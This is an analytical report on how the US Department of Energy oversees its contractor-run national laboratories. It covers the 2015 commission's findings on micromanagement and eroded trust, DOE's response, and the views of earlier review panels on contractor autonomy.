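# Erosion of contractor autonomy at US Department of Energy national laboratories

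## How are the laboratories run, and what freedom was the contractor promised?

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns 17 national laboratories, whose work ranges from nuclear weapons and particle physics to energy technology and radioactive waste cleanup. Federal employees operate one, and outside organizations operate the other 16 under long contracts with the government. These contractors are universities, nonprofits, industrial firms, and joint ventures among them. Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues (2015), in *Executive Report*, put the system's workforce at more than 55,000 people and its fiscal year 2014 budget at $14.3 billion, of which DOE supplied $11.7 billion.

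The Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories, which Congress ordered in 2014 (the 2015 commission, for short), concluded that DOE had come to micromanage work it had hired contractors to manage. Whether that complaint is fair depends on what the government promised the contractors, and that promise is less of a legal guarantee than one might expect.

### The wartime contract

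In 1943 the US Army, which was running the Manhattan Project, contracted with the University of California to manage the secret New Mexico laboratory that became Los Alamos. The university hired and paid the scientists and bought their equipment. The Army owned and guarded the site and decided that the laboratory would build an atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 formalized this kind of contract and created the Atomic Energy Commission, a forerunner of DOE.

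The usual reason given for not putting the scientists on the federal payroll is the civil service. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021) describes a belief, common in the war and since, that the government is too inflexible an employer to recruit and keep scientific talent. A contractor's employees are not subject to many federal rules on pay and hiring. Glauthier and colleagues add that a contractor brings management practices from its own organization and can shift people and money into a new field as national needs change. *Actions Needed to Strengthen Acquisition Planning for Management and Operating Contracts* (2016), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reports a more practical reason from DOE officials, who said that these contracts take fewer federal staff to manage than other kinds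 do. The contracts need fewer federal staff only as long as those staff leave the management to the contractor.

All of this is testimony, much of it from people inside the arrangement. One could check it against the National Energy Technology Laboratory, the only one without a contractor, where DOE's own employees work on coal, oil and natural gas. Glauthier and colleagues judged that its research had not consistently matched that of the best national laboratories, and they thought its research staff would do better in the long run under a contractor. But the laboratory is also a contracting office for DOE's fossil energy programs, and only about 10 percent of its funding supports its own research. The rest goes elsewhere or pays for program management. The director's other duties could explain the weaker results as well as federal employment could. The commission blamed both, and their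 effects can't be separated with a single case.

### Three overlapping labels

People often use three terms for the other 16 laboratories as if they were synonyms.

At a *government-owned, contractor-operated* (GOCO) facility, the government owns the site and equipment, and an outside organization runs the facility and employs the staff. The term can apply to an ammunition factory as well as a laboratory.

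DOE runs its contractor-operated laboratories under *management and operating contracts*. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's rulebook for buying goods and services, defines these in *Subpart 17.6* (2026) as agreements under which an agency hires a contractor to operate, maintain or support an establishment on the government's behalf. The government must own or control the establishment, which must do research, development, special production or testing and be devoted wholly or mainly to one or more of the agency's major programs. The regulation also describes a "special, close relationship" between the government and the contractor, and long-term work that calls for an orderly handover of people and projects when the contractor changes. DOE had 22 of these contracts at the end of fiscal year 2015 and spent almost $19 billion on them that year. GAO reports that, by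 DOE's account, no other agency uses them.

*Federally funded research and development center* (FFRDC) is a status that a federal agency, called the sponsor, gives to a research body with which it wants a long and unusually close relationship.

Each of the 16 DOE laboratories is government-owned, is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), and is run under a management and operating contract, but these three features do not always occur together. Of DOE's 22 management and operating contracts in 2015, 16 covered FFRDCs. The other six covered places such as nuclear weapons plants, a nuclear waste repository and the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of oil. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory is an FFRDC with a different type of contract, because NASA has no legal authority to use DOE's type. Government ownership is not a required part of FFRDC status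 either. The Congressional Research Service describes all FFRDCs as government-owned, and the 1967 memorandum that gave them that name made ownership a condition, but the current regulation does not.

### What the regulation grants and forbids

Section 35.017 of the FAR has long contained the definition of a research center. In the codified text, *Part 35* (2026), a center meets a "special long-term research or development need" that the government's own staff and ordinary contractors cannot meet as effectively. To do that job, a center, unlike an ordinary contractor, gets access to government and suppliers' data, including sensitive and proprietary data, and to government employees and facilities. The government also encourages long relationships, on the theory that continuity attracts good people. The Congressional Research Service notes that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had been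 operating under the same contract since 1964.

Because of this access, a center must operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It may not compete with private firms for federal work, although its parent organization may do so in its other business. It may work for other agencies only on terms the sponsor has set, and it may not manufacture in quantity unless legislation allows it. The sponsoring agreement lasts at most five years. Before each renewal, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center and whether someone else could do the work, and the head of the agency must approve the decision.

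The regulation's wording and numbering are changing. A 2025 executive order set off a rewrite of the whole regulation, and the FAR Council, which is responsible for it, released a new Part 35 on July 24 of that year, according to the council's *New Model Deviation Text Posted* (2025). DOE posted its own copy of the council's *Part 35* (2025) that August. In the council's *FAR Overhaul*, the rules on research centers are now at 35.401 to 35.409, and those on management and operating contracts have moved from subpart 17.6 to 17.7 in the new Part 17. Virtually all federal agencies have adopted the new text as a "deviation", an authorized departure from the codified rules, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. On September 18, 2026, the council formally proposed making these parts permanent, with comments due a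 month later.

The substance of the rules for research centers has hardly changed, though one prohibition is firmer. The older text said only that centers were not intended to use their privileged access to compete with the private sector, while the new text says they "must not". The FAR Council also cut two passages that bear more directly on contractors' freedom, though they concern research contracts in general. One called for an environment of "reasonable flexibility and minimum administrative burden" in contracted research, and the other called for work statements that leave contractors free to innovate.

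I would not make too much of that loss, since those passages were exhortations to contracting officers

 and gave no contractor a right it could enforce. Neither version of the rules on research centers gives one either. A center may be an "autonomous organization", but the phrase concerns its separation from a parent company or university, and the "independence" in the text stands next to "objectivity" and concerns the center's judgment. A contractor looking for a clause that keeps federal officials out of its hiring or purchasing will not find it there. The promise rests on practice, on the terms of each contract, and on a shared understanding of who does what.

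### The "what" and the "how"

As Glauthier and colleagues describe that understanding, the government decides "what" the nation needs from its laboratories, and the contractor and its laboratory decide "how" to deliver it. DOE gives direction, which the commission distinguished from management. In the program to extend the life of the W76-1 nuclear warhead, for example, the government wanted a service life of 60 years instead of the original 20, without nuclear testing. The laboratories' job was to work out how to be confident in the aging weapon, and they helped computer manufacturers develop faster machines for this kind of work.

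In a hypothetical but ordinary case, Congress appropriates money for research on battery materials, some of it to be done at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. Congress decides the amount and what it may pay for. The money goes to DOE's Office of Science, the headquarters office that oversees ten laboratories doing mostly unclassified research. Its program managers decide which questions about batteries matter, how much of the money Argonne gets, and what results they expect by when. They may well ask the laboratories for ideas first. DOE then issues a work authorization, which adds the task to the existing contract. GAO found that DOE could add or change requirements this way quickly, sometimes within weeks.

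The site office, a federal office at the laboratory, comes next. Its manager and contracting officers oversee the contract, checking whether the task falls within it and whether the contractor is meeting its safety, security and financial obligations, but they are not supposed to choose the battery chemistry.

The contractor (UChicago Argonne, LLC, in 2014) picks the laboratory director with DOE's consent, supplies the management systems, and answers to DOE for the whole operation. The director decides which division takes the work, whom to hire and what to buy. The scientist chooses the compounds and designs the experiments.

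The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), rather than the Office of Science, oversees Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. NNSA is a separately organized agency within DOE, established in 2000 and responsible for the nuclear stockpile. It calls its site offices field offices. GAO found that NNSA's laboratory contractors were companies whose members generally included for-profit firms, while a university or nonprofit body usually helped run DOE's other laboratories.

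The line between DOE deciding what work to do and contractors deciding how to do it is blurry. DOE officials told GAO that contractors often develop the vision and strategy for a site. DOE also makes decisions about method, both through safety orders and through milestones, which can be so detailed that they determine how the work is done. It writes many such safety orders into its contracts, where they bind the contractor.

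The autonomy promised in the contract belongs to the contractor, which can change while the laboratory remains. The University of California held the Los Alamos contract in 1943, but by 2014 the holder was Los Alamos National Security, LLC, a company in which the university was one partner. Glauthier and colleagues observed that a laboratory answers only to its government customer, while a contractor ideally also answers to its partners, its shareholders and the public. They complained that DOE's contracts did little to involve the parent organizations. When a federal official overrules a purchase, the contractor loses authority it held under the contract, but the laboratory's director and staff feel the loss.

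### What management autonomy covers

In this report, *management autonomy* means the contractor's authority to decide how to do the work, including research methods, staffing, purchasing, business systems, and the movement of funds within a program. It is much broader than scientific freedom, so the government could take over much of the management without interfering in any experiment. GAO found that mission-support activities, such as looking after buildings, security and internal audit, generally made up about 25 to 50 percent of contractors' total costs in fiscal year 2015, and that subcontracts made up about 30 to 50 percent. The two categories overlap, and the figures include the weapons plants.

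Contractor autonomy has never included the choice of mission. A contractor that thinks batteries are a waste of money can say so, but must then do the battery research or give up the contract. Autonomy has also never meant freedom to move money against the terms of an appropriation, ignore safety and security law, or avoid audits. Audits are necessary because the public carries nearly all the financial risk. Under these cost-reimbursement contracts, the government pays the contractor's allowable costs plus a fee, and it pays those costs whether or not the contractor completes the work.

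It is less clear whether this freedom was a founding term of the bargain or a reward for good conduct. Glauthier and colleagues, who wanted more of it, wrote that it "is not granted but rather must be earned", through performance and openness on both sides. On that view, a laboratory that conceals a cost overrun or mishandles secrets has no claim to be left alone, and closer supervision of it is part of the bargain. The commission's conditions were that the response should match the severity of the failure and apply only to the laboratory responsible. By this standard, autonomy has eroded where controls outlast the failure that prompted them or spread to laboratories that had no part in it.

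## What did the 2015 commission find?

Section 319 of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2014, directed the Secretary of Energy to set up the commission. Congress asked it whether the laboratories' work matched DOE's priorities, whether they duplicated one another, whether they were the right size, and whether they could meet the country's future energy and security needs. Congress also asked about overhead costs and the effects of DOE's oversight. The commission's finding about micromanagement addresses only the question about oversight.

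Glauthier and colleagues judged the laboratories favorably on most other points. They concluded that the research was of high quality and generally matched DOE's missions, that duplication was not excessive, and that the laboratories were not inefficient overall. These findings make the complaint about oversight harder to weigh. The laboratories were doing good science even if DOE was restricting them too much, and the commission's chapter on trust does not estimate how much more they would have done with greater freedom.

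### The commissioners and their method

T.J. Glauthier, a former deputy secretary of energy, and Jared Cohon, a former president of Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the commission. The other seven members were Norman Augustine, Wanda Austin, Charles Elachi, Paul Fleury, Susan Hockfield, Richard Meserve and Cherry Murray. The group was expert but unlikely to doubt the FFRDC model. Several members had experience in contractor-run research. Elachi was then the director of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and Austin headed the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that runs an FFRDC for the Air Force. Augustine had recently co-chaired another congressional panel, on the nuclear weapons laboratories, and the commission endorsed several of that panel's findings. The supporting staff came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which also runs FFRDCs.

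Congress originally wanted the answers by February 2015, nine months after the commission was formed. Ernest Moniz, then Secretary of Energy, and Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the subcommittee that writes DOE's budget, agreed to split the work into two phases, the first on missions and planning and the second on operations and oversight. For the first phase's *Interim Report of the Commission* (Cohon, Glauthier and colleagues, 2015), the commissioners and staff read earlier studies, visited five laboratories, and held semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer works from prepared questions but can follow up on the answers. The commission published its final report, with unanimous conclusions, on October 28, 2015. By then it had visited all 17 laboratories, interviewed staff at more than 100 offices in government and elsewhere, and heard 85 witnesses at monthly public meetings.

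The commission also obtained from every laboratory a list of the audits, inspections and reviews it had undergone in fiscal year 2014. DOE's chief financial officer supplied counts of the separate compartments into which the department divides laboratory budgets. The commission tabulated the fees in each contract and compared the laboratories' overhead rates with those of universities. These figures are the firmest part of its case, but the counts of inspections and budget compartments cover a single year, so they can't show that oversight had grown. The commission based its claim that the relationship had eroded, and everything it wrote about trust, on what people told it and on the reports of earlier panels. It did not list a staff survey among its methods.

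In one case, the testimony contradicted the commission's expectations. Laboratory directors may spend a small share of their budgets on research of their own choosing, through the Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) program. DOE reviews every LDRD project individually, and there were 1,662 of them in fiscal year 2014. In the interim report, Cohon and colleagues suspected that this was "excessively costly and burdensome". In the second phase, both the laboratories and DOE headquarters said that the reviews were not a burden. The commission still objected to them, because approving projects one at a time did not fit its idea of a trusted partnership. It suggested that Congress consider periodic audits or sampling instead. This suggests that the commission objected to some of DOE's controls on principle, and would have done so even where they imposed little burden.

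Staff at all 17 laboratories complained to the commission during its visits that federal travel restrictions dating from 2012 were keeping scientists away from technical conferences. Such wide agreement is hard to dismiss because the laboratories have different contractors and missions, although staff who had lost travel had an obvious reason to complain.

### How distrust feeds on itself

The commission wrote that "there is fault on both sides." It found that the laboratories do not fully trust DOE, so they keep quiet about contacts with Congress and other agencies. They are also slow to tell DOE about emerging problems, and they start work "below the radar" to build new programs and claim territory in new fields. The commission also found that DOE does not trust the laboratories to keep it informed about technical progress, spending, safety or security, so it adds milestones, divides budgets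 more finely, and prescribes how to do the work.

Suppose a laboratory falls three months behind on a new detector and says nothing, hoping to catch up. The program manager at headquarters hears about the delay from a congressional aide. The next year's funding comes with monthly milestones, and the laboratory needs federal approval to move money between parts of the project. Its managers conclude that bad news reduces their discretion, so they are even slower to share it next time. The commission did not state that last step, but its account implies it, since it attributed the laboratories' secrecy to distrust of DOE.

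The commission did not settle whether DOE's overreach or the laboratories' secrecy came first. If the laboratories hid things first, much of the oversight was a reasonable reaction, and the laboratories should open up before DOE loosens its control. If DOE overreached first, the secrecy looks more like self-defense. The commission's emphasis shifted during the study. In the summary of their interim report, Cohon and colleagues attributed the excessive control to risk aversion, made worse by differing attitudes toward risk at headquarters and in the site offices. The summary did not mention secrecy at the laboratories. Eight months and 12 laboratory visits later, the commission also placed some of the blame on the laboratories.

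Congress was also involved in the dispute between DOE and its laboratories. Glauthier and colleagues wrote that high-profile failures in security, safety and project management at certain laboratories had led Congress to tighten its budget controls on DOE and order more studies. They also wrote that DOE had reacted to criticism of a few contractors by becoming more prescriptive with all of them. By the commission's own standard, DOE's clearest fault was extending these controls to blameless laboratories.

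The commission found that some laboratories, especially those under the Office of Science, had much better relationships with their overseers than others did. It singled out Pacific Northwest and Brookhaven, whose relationships with their site offices and with headquarters were much stronger than a decade earlier.

Those two cases are more informative than the general contrast between the Office of Science and NNSA. NNSA's laboratories handle nuclear weapons and secrets, so one would expect closer supervision there even if trust were high. Pacific Northwest and Brookhaven each improved their relationship with the department while remaining contractor-run, so the contractual form does not by itself prevent a good relationship. But both belong to the Office of Science, so neither case shows that a weapons laboratory could do the same. The commission's executive volume also does not explain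 what the two laboratories or their site offices did differently, which would be the most useful information for other laboratories.

### Authority in exchange for openness

The commission recommended that DOE delegate more authority to the laboratories over how to do their work. In return, the laboratories would tell DOE their plans in advance, then keep it informed of their progress and results. They would do this through an annual operating plan, which DOE and each laboratory would write together.

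The plan would be under ten pages. It would set out the laboratory's main activities for DOE in the coming year, with rough funding levels compared with the year before, and its top priorities and milestones. It would also cover work for other agencies, collaborations with business, the use of facilities shared with outside scientists, building priorities, and major changes such as new hiring. The commissioners were worried about creating another planning exercise, even writing "NOT" in capitals, and wanted the contents to come from plans and budgets that DOE already had. The closest existing model they found was the much more detailed ten-year plan that each Office of Science laboratory updates every year.

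Once both sides had agreed on the plan, DOE would let the laboratory carry it out, as long as the laboratory stayed within the plan and the law. In the earlier Argonne example, the plan would record the scale of the battery research and what DOE hoped to have by the end of the year. Argonne could then rearrange the work without seeking approval each time. If it saw an opening outside the plan, it would have to raise this with DOE before starting a project. It would still answer for its science, finances, safety and environmental compliance.

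The commission wanted laboratories that had earned DOE's trust to get more of this freedom. It wanted a range of penalties for laboratories that broke the bargain, such as withdrawing particular authorities or attaching more milestones to their funding until performance improved. It considered freedom a better incentive than money, and recommended replacing the yearly award fee with a fixed fee.

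The commission did not address a weakness in its proposal. It described the plan as a document between "trusting partners", and more than an addendum to the contract, but the laboratories that most needed the plan were the ones where the partners did not trust each other. DOE would also decide whether a laboratory had earned its freedom, and a new program manager who restored the old approvals would be breaking an understanding, with no obvious penalty. Reliance on informal understandings had already left contractor autonomy exposed.

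### Thirty-six recommendations and one critic

The final report contains 36 recommendations under six themes: recognizing the laboratories' value, rebuilding trust, maintaining the alignment and quality of research, maximizing its impact, managing effectively and efficiently, and ensuring lasting change. Fourteen concern rebuilding trust, including the operating plan, the fixed fee, and proposals for lighter rules, fewer inspections, and larger blocks of funding.

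The commission also listed who should act on each recommendation. For the 14 on trust, it named DOE in 13 and the laboratories in only two, those on restoring the partnership and writing the operating plan. This imbalance is surprising, since the commission found both sides at fault. One explanation is that DOE holds most of the formal controls, so only DOE can remove them, whereas it is hard to devise procedural changes that would make a laboratory director more candid. Still, a skeptical federal official could fairly say that the commission asked DOE for specific concessions and the laboratories mostly for better behavior.

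The sharpest published criticism of the commission's report came from the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts that endorsed both the report and the fixed fee. In its *Task Force comments on the Final Report of the Commission* (2016), the board called the report "a thorough recitation of a well-told story" and said the commission's support for the existing system would have been more convincing if it had compared that system with quite different ways of organizing laboratories. The commission's comparisons were narrower. *Technical Chapters and Appendices* (Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues, 2015), the second volume of the final report, compares inspections at DOE laboratories with those at other federal laboratories, and budget controls with those at other FFRDCs. Such comparisons can indicate whether DOE supervises its contractors more heavily than other sponsors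 do, but not whether contractors are the right people to run the laboratories.

The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board also noted that the recommendations had no timeline and did not specify which DOE office should carry out each one. In its experience, bureaucratic interests greatly delayed good proposals unless the secretary intervened directly.

### DOE's answer

DOE published its formal response in February 2016. *DOE Responds to Commission Finding Dysfunctional Relationship Between Department and National Labs* (Ambrose, 2016) reports that the department described what it had done and planned to do in the spirit of the recommendations, without agreeing or disagreeing with each one. In his foreword, Moniz accepted the main diagnosis, agreeing that oversight had become "increasingly transactional rather than strategically mission-driven", meaning that officials were checking individual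 actions when they should have been judging results. Glauthier and Cohon told Congress that the response was "quite supportive".

DOE and the commission's co-chairs openly disagreed about who should track the reforms. The commission had asked for a standing body that would do this and report to both Congress and DOE. DOE proposed using the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, but Ambrose reports that the co-chairs doubted the board could be independent enough. The laboratory directors worried that a new body would become an intermediary between them, DOE and Congress. The board itself had suggested a group of DOE's three under secretaries, which would have been even less independent.

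DOE's response is hard to grade because it avoids saying yes or no to each proposal, so the department's later actions are a better guide. According to the Department of Energy's *Letters from TJ Glauthier and Jared Cohon* (2016), Moniz invited both former co-chairs that fall to review progress on the commitments. In his letter of November 30, Glauthier (2016) drew on meetings at DOE, the White House and Congress, return visits to Livermore, Argonne, SLAC and the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), and calls to several other labs. He had reasons to be generous, since he was assessing progress on his own recommendations, at the secretary's request, in the last weeks of an administration whose work he wanted the next one to continue. His tone is warm throughout, which makes his reservations stronger evidence than his praise.

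DOE and the laboratories had set up a joint group to overhaul how the department writes its directives. The number undergoing major revision fell from 90 to 24 that year, which Glauthier considered significant because constant changes were disruptive. However, the figure measures only how many directives were changing, so a laboratory could benefit from fewer changes and still have to follow all of its old directives.

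DOE took a partial step on fees at one laboratory, Sandia. When it invited bids for the contract to run the lab, it offered a smaller incentive fee and a larger fixed fee.

Delegation had improved in some areas. The laboratories had regained most decisions about conference travel, and a new contract at SLAC let Stanford University, which runs the laboratory, use its own policies instead of DOE directives in areas such as personnel and cybersecurity. There was less progress on the operating plan, which was central to the bargain. Glauthier found only "a couple of pilot projects" in which any annual agreement gave a laboratory more day-to-day authority. He knew of no broad area in which program offices and laboratories were trying to agree more fully on the year's goals so that the laboratories could have more say over methods. Laboratories still needed approvals for spending and milestones.

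One of the pilots, at NREL, shows what the commission had in mind. NREL and the DOE office that oversees it agreed on the subjects and the total budget for the year's LDRD projects. NREL then chose the projects itself and remained accountable for the choices. It could tell the winners well before the fiscal year began, so they could start promptly, and it was considering making some awards throughout the year instead of once. The program is small, and the commission had already heard that the ordinary approvals were not burdensome. The pilot therefore shows that the trade can work where the stakes are low, but not how DOE would behave if a laboratory used its new freedom badly.

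Local practice also varied widely. Under a new policy, site offices were supposed to rely more on the laboratories' internal reviews and inspect less themselves. At one NNSA laboratory where site office and laboratory staff worked closely together, people expected local inspections and audits to fall by as much as 40 percent. Glauthier saw little sign of change at two other sites. At one laboratory, DOE continued its usual inspections and audits in addition to inspections for compliance with international management standards.

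He worried most that the next administration would reverse the progress, and also that reforms at the top would never reach daily operations. He still wanted a body outside DOE to track progress. Under the separation of powers, Congress could not make requests directly to the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, and a future secretary might let the board's laboratory task force lapse. He recommended exploring a small standing panel at the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine that would report to Congress every year. The Academies' leaders were willing to look into it if Congress and the secretary were interested.

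## Did other panels reach the same conclusion?

Most panels agreed with the commission about what was wrong but disagreed about what to do. Glauthier and colleagues counted more than 50 studies over four decades that criticized the relationship between DOE and its laboratories. Reviewers repeatedly objected to micromanagement, tight budget controls, and too many inspections and requests for data.

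The agreement was narrower than that number suggests, because most of the studies dealt with nuclear weapons work and the laboratories and plants that do it. The commission knew of only two earlier reviews as broad as its own, one from 1995 that covered ten laboratories and one from 2013.

### Taking the laboratories out of government

After the Cold War ended and the government stopped testing nuclear weapons, DOE asked a task force of the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board to propose alternative futures for its large laboratories. Robert Galvin, a former chairman of Motorola, led the 23 members, whom Physics Today described in 1995 as mainly corporate executives and academic scientists. Most had no long association with DOE or the laboratories. They spent ten months on the study and gathered evidence by inviting people who worked in the system to describe it. Their report was *Alternative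 Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (1995), also called the Galvin report.

The task force answered DOE's questions, which were largely about missions, but decided that the way the government ran the laboratories was a more basic problem. In its view, federal officials had taken over so much of the management that contractor operation existed mostly in name. It blamed Congress for prescribing the work in detail, and DOE for adding further prescriptions so that nobody could accuse it of inattention.

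The task force supported this with some forty anecdotes. In one, a contractor's employee with only an indirect connection to a laboratory's main work had a car accident, and afterwards everyone who drove on laboratory business had to take defensive driving lessons. In another, a laboratory that wanted to outsource its cafeteria had to write a complete workforce restructuring plan for 22 workers. These stories show that silly rules existed, but not how common they were or what they cost. The task force's one broader figure came from a study of 13 DOE laboratories, where spending on environment, safety and health doubled between 1985 and 1990 while measures such as lost workdays and radiation exposure stayed level or got worse. But some of that money presumably went to environmental compliance, which wouldn't reduce lost workdays.

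The task force wanted to "corporatize" the laboratories. One or more new nonprofit corporations would run them, under trustees appointed by the president for staggered terms. Congress would appropriate money in a few broad blocks, and DOE would become a customer that bought research from the laboratories and, in later years, could buy it elsewhere. DOE's field offices might have no role. Members disagreed about whether to include the weapons laboratories.

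The task force expected this to make the laboratories 20 to 50 percent more effective. The evidence for that figure was weak. It came from people at the laboratories, whose guesses about how much a reorganization would save ranged from 10 to 50 percent, and from what the task force took to be the usual gains from quality programs in private industry. The task force's comparison of DOE to a first-rate commercial customer, which buys a result at a given price and doesn't audit its supplier, is also weak. DOE reimburses its contractors' costs even when the work fails, so it has more reason to audit them.

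The report also proposed a fallback in case the government insisted on keeping the contractor system. Under it, DOE would judge laboratories by their performance, stop regulating their safety itself, budget for several years at a time, and oversee each laboratory through a single contracting office. DOE's response was closer to the fallback. According to the American Institute of Physics, the department was "not persuaded" by the corporate model and offered a management plan instead. It promised to reform its directives, reduce audits, and develop outside regulation of the laboratories.

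### Repairing the relationship

The next two panels wanted to keep the contractor system and make it work. Congress asked the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, to review the quality of science and engineering at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Its first report, on management, came out in 2012. For the council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013), a committee visited all three laboratories, held open meetings, read the contracts, and talked with dozens of scientists and engineers as well as the directors and NNSA officials.

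The committee found persistent mistrust, particularly at Los Alamos and Livermore, where the site offices existed largely to check compliance with operating rules. A senior scientist at Los Alamos wrote that he needed five people's signatures to attend a physics meeting. An employee who had worked at Livermore for more than 30 years thought efficiency had fallen by at least half in 20 years. Staff at all three laboratories said the steps required for purchasing and safety checks were making experiments harder to do, and the committee worried that scientists would do fewer of them.

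Many witnesses told the National Research Council that the problems came from the new contracts at Los Alamos and Livermore, under which partnerships that included industrial firms had replaced the University of California and earned much higher fees. But the committee asked repeatedly for examples of the fees distorting scientific management and received none. Many of the worst problems also existed at Sandia, which had not gone through that change. When the committee asked where the heavy procedures came from, neither the staff nor their managers could say. Apart from layoffs at Livermore, it found no rise in turnover among scientists and engineers, and Los Alamos's postdoctoral program was the largest it had ever been.

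In September 2013, the National Research Council assessed the research itself in a second report. According to *New report reviews science and engineering quality at national security laboratories* (2013), the council called the capabilities behind the laboratories' stockpile and nonproliferation work "healthy and vibrant". It found no quality problems that would prevent the laboratories from certifying the nuclear stockpile, but warned that several unresolved issues could erode their work. The two reports are compatible if the bureaucracy was frustrating people but had not yet visibly damaged the science. They are harder to reconcile with the claim that efficiency had halved, unless the laboratories had started with far more capacity than they needed.

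The committee proposed that NNSA and each laboratory write memoranda of understanding setting out who decides what. Performance against these memoranda would be assessed every year for five years and reported to Congress. A technical advisory committee could settle scientific disputes before they reached NNSA's leaders or Congress, as some already had.

The National Academy of Public Administration, a congressionally chartered nonprofit that advises on government management, reported in January 2013. Congress's appropriations committees had requested the study in response to two conflicting complaints. Their staff thought DOE was too lenient and were annoyed that contractors had collected nearly all of the available fee on major projects that, in the staff's view, had not delivered. The laboratory directors thought DOE was too strict and had sent the Secretary of Energy a list of 20 policies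 and practices they considered burdensome and unnecessary.

The National Academy of Public Administration's *Positioning DOE's Labs for the Future* (2013) drew on interviews with officials at DOE headquarters, nine laboratories and their site offices, and on a study of six research centers with other sponsors, including NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The six-member panel's verdict was milder than those of 1995 and 2012. It thought the laboratories were mostly doing important work successfully and that DOE's evaluations were holding them to account. It supported DOE's effort to stop checking individual transactions and rely instead on contractor assurance systems, in which the laboratories monitor themselves through metrics and internal reviews. But some of these systems were less mature than others, and the panel advised DOE to "trust but verify".

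The panel recommended replacing award fees with small fixed fees. It also asked Congress to have an outside commission spend two years studying the laboratories' strategic future, and Congress ordered the 2015 commission a year later.

The directors' list shows how hard it is to tell whether a reform has worked. According to DOE, only one of the 20 items was unresolved when the panel reported, but some laboratory officials objected that DOE had "resolved" certain items by deciding to do nothing. Glauthier and colleagues wrote, apparently about the same exercise, that the controversial policies remained in effect.

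### Changing the overseer

Congress set up the Augustine–Mies panel to examine the whole nuclear weapons enterprise, including its production plants, and to consider alternatives. Its co-chairs were Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin who later sat on the 2015 commission, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had led US Strategic Command. Augustine later testified that the panel had relied on its 12 members' decades of experience with nuclear matters and reviewed thousands of pages of documents (*Prepared Statement by Co-Chairman Mr. Norman Augustine*, 2016).

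The panel's co-chairs reached a conclusion about NNSA's separate status within DOE before the panel had made any recommendations. In March 2014, *Governance Panel to Congress* (Schneider and Jacobson 2014) reported that Augustine, one of the co-chairs, had told a House subcommittee that the NNSA experiment had failed.

The panel's final report, in November, identified five problems: national leaders had lost focus on the nuclear mission since the end of the Cold War, the government had badly implemented the law creating NNSA, and NNSA lacked proven management practices, worked poorly with its military customers, and had a "dysfunctional" relationship with the contractors at its sites. Contractor autonomy was thus one part of a larger complaint about government. Mies (2016), in *Prepared Statement by Co-Chairman, Admiral Richard Mies, U.S. Navy (Retired)*, counted 19 major recommendations.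 The most prominent, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Augustine Confident in NNSA Governance Panel Recommendations* (2014), was to move NNSA back into DOE. Jacobson (2014), in *NNSA Governance Advisory Panel Likely to Call for Strengthening NNSA Within DOE*, had reported that summer that the panel would not go as far as recommending a transfer to the Defense Department or a standalone agency.

Galvin's task force wanted DOE to become a distant customer. The Augustine–Mies panel wanted nearly the opposite, a clearer line of authority inside the department. A laboratory might gain from this change if it had to satisfy fewer officials, but it might also end up with a stronger overseer that required just as many approvals.

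A Secretary of Energy Advisory Board task force was studying the laboratories' health and management at about the same time, and reported in June 2015. Glauthier and colleagues listed its work among the influences on two Office of Science pilots, both of which were attempts to repair the existing system. One would remove low-risk requirements, such as approvals for foreign travel, from a laboratory's contract, and the other would explore a simpler agreement for SLAC.

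A joint panel of the National Academies and the National Academy of Public Administration began tracking NNSA's reforms in 2016. Discussion groups and repeated site visits allowed it to compare the same organizations over several years. The panel concluded in *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020) that the relationship was no longer the "dysfunctional" one of 2014. The improvement was clearest among senior managers. Some bench scientists still could not tell whose approval they needed, and laboratory and plant staff still expected long delays whenever a decision went to headquarters.

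The panel also drew on a 2019 list of 91 burdensome regulations that NNSA had compiled with its contractors. DOE and NNSA requirements made up 72 percent of the list, and the rest came from other federal rules, statutes, and reporting requirements in the contracts. NNSA had committed to reviewing 16 of the 91 that year. It had also tried to limit unauthorized requests for data, but few contractor staff noticed any relief.

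Some of the paperwork that scientists complained about came from the contractor's own management, perhaps in response to real or imagined pressure from NNSA. The panel also described a parent company, mainly in the production business, whose methods worked very well at the weapons plant it ran but considerably less well at its laboratory. So if DOE withdrew, the contractor would gain freedom, but its scientists would not necessarily. The panel recommended an annual survey of burdens and asked NNSA to look for places where the contractors were too cautious.

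### How independent were the panels?

The panels overlapped in membership. Augustine and Glauthier each served on both the 2014 panel and the 2015 commission. Victoria Tschinkel sat on Galvin's task force and, 18 years later, on the National Academy of Public Administration's panel. According to the National Research Council, Cherry Murray, another 2015 commissioner, had reviewed a draft of its 2012 report but was not asked to endorse the conclusions.

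The panels also built on each other's work. To choose topics for its second phase, the 2015 commission sorted the recommendations of earlier studies and ranked them partly by how often they recurred. It then investigated budget controls, directives and inspections, among other things, and found problems with all three. Its new data on these subjects are evidence, but its choice of subjects does not independently confirm that they were the right ones to study. On another topic, confused lines of authority, the commission simply endorsed the Augustine–Mies report.

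Much of the testimony came from the same kinds of people. Physics Today wrote that Galvin's panel had "responded to the complaints of the lab directors", and the directors' list of grievances helped prompt the 2013 study. *Nuclear security agency and weapons labs at odds* (Physics Today, 2012) reported that several former directors were giving Congress much the same account as the National Research Council. Laboratory directors can be right about what slows them down, but they have a stake in what the panels conclude. Still, their complaints persisted for 20 years, through many changes of staff and contractor, so it is unlikely that a few disgruntled managers invented them.

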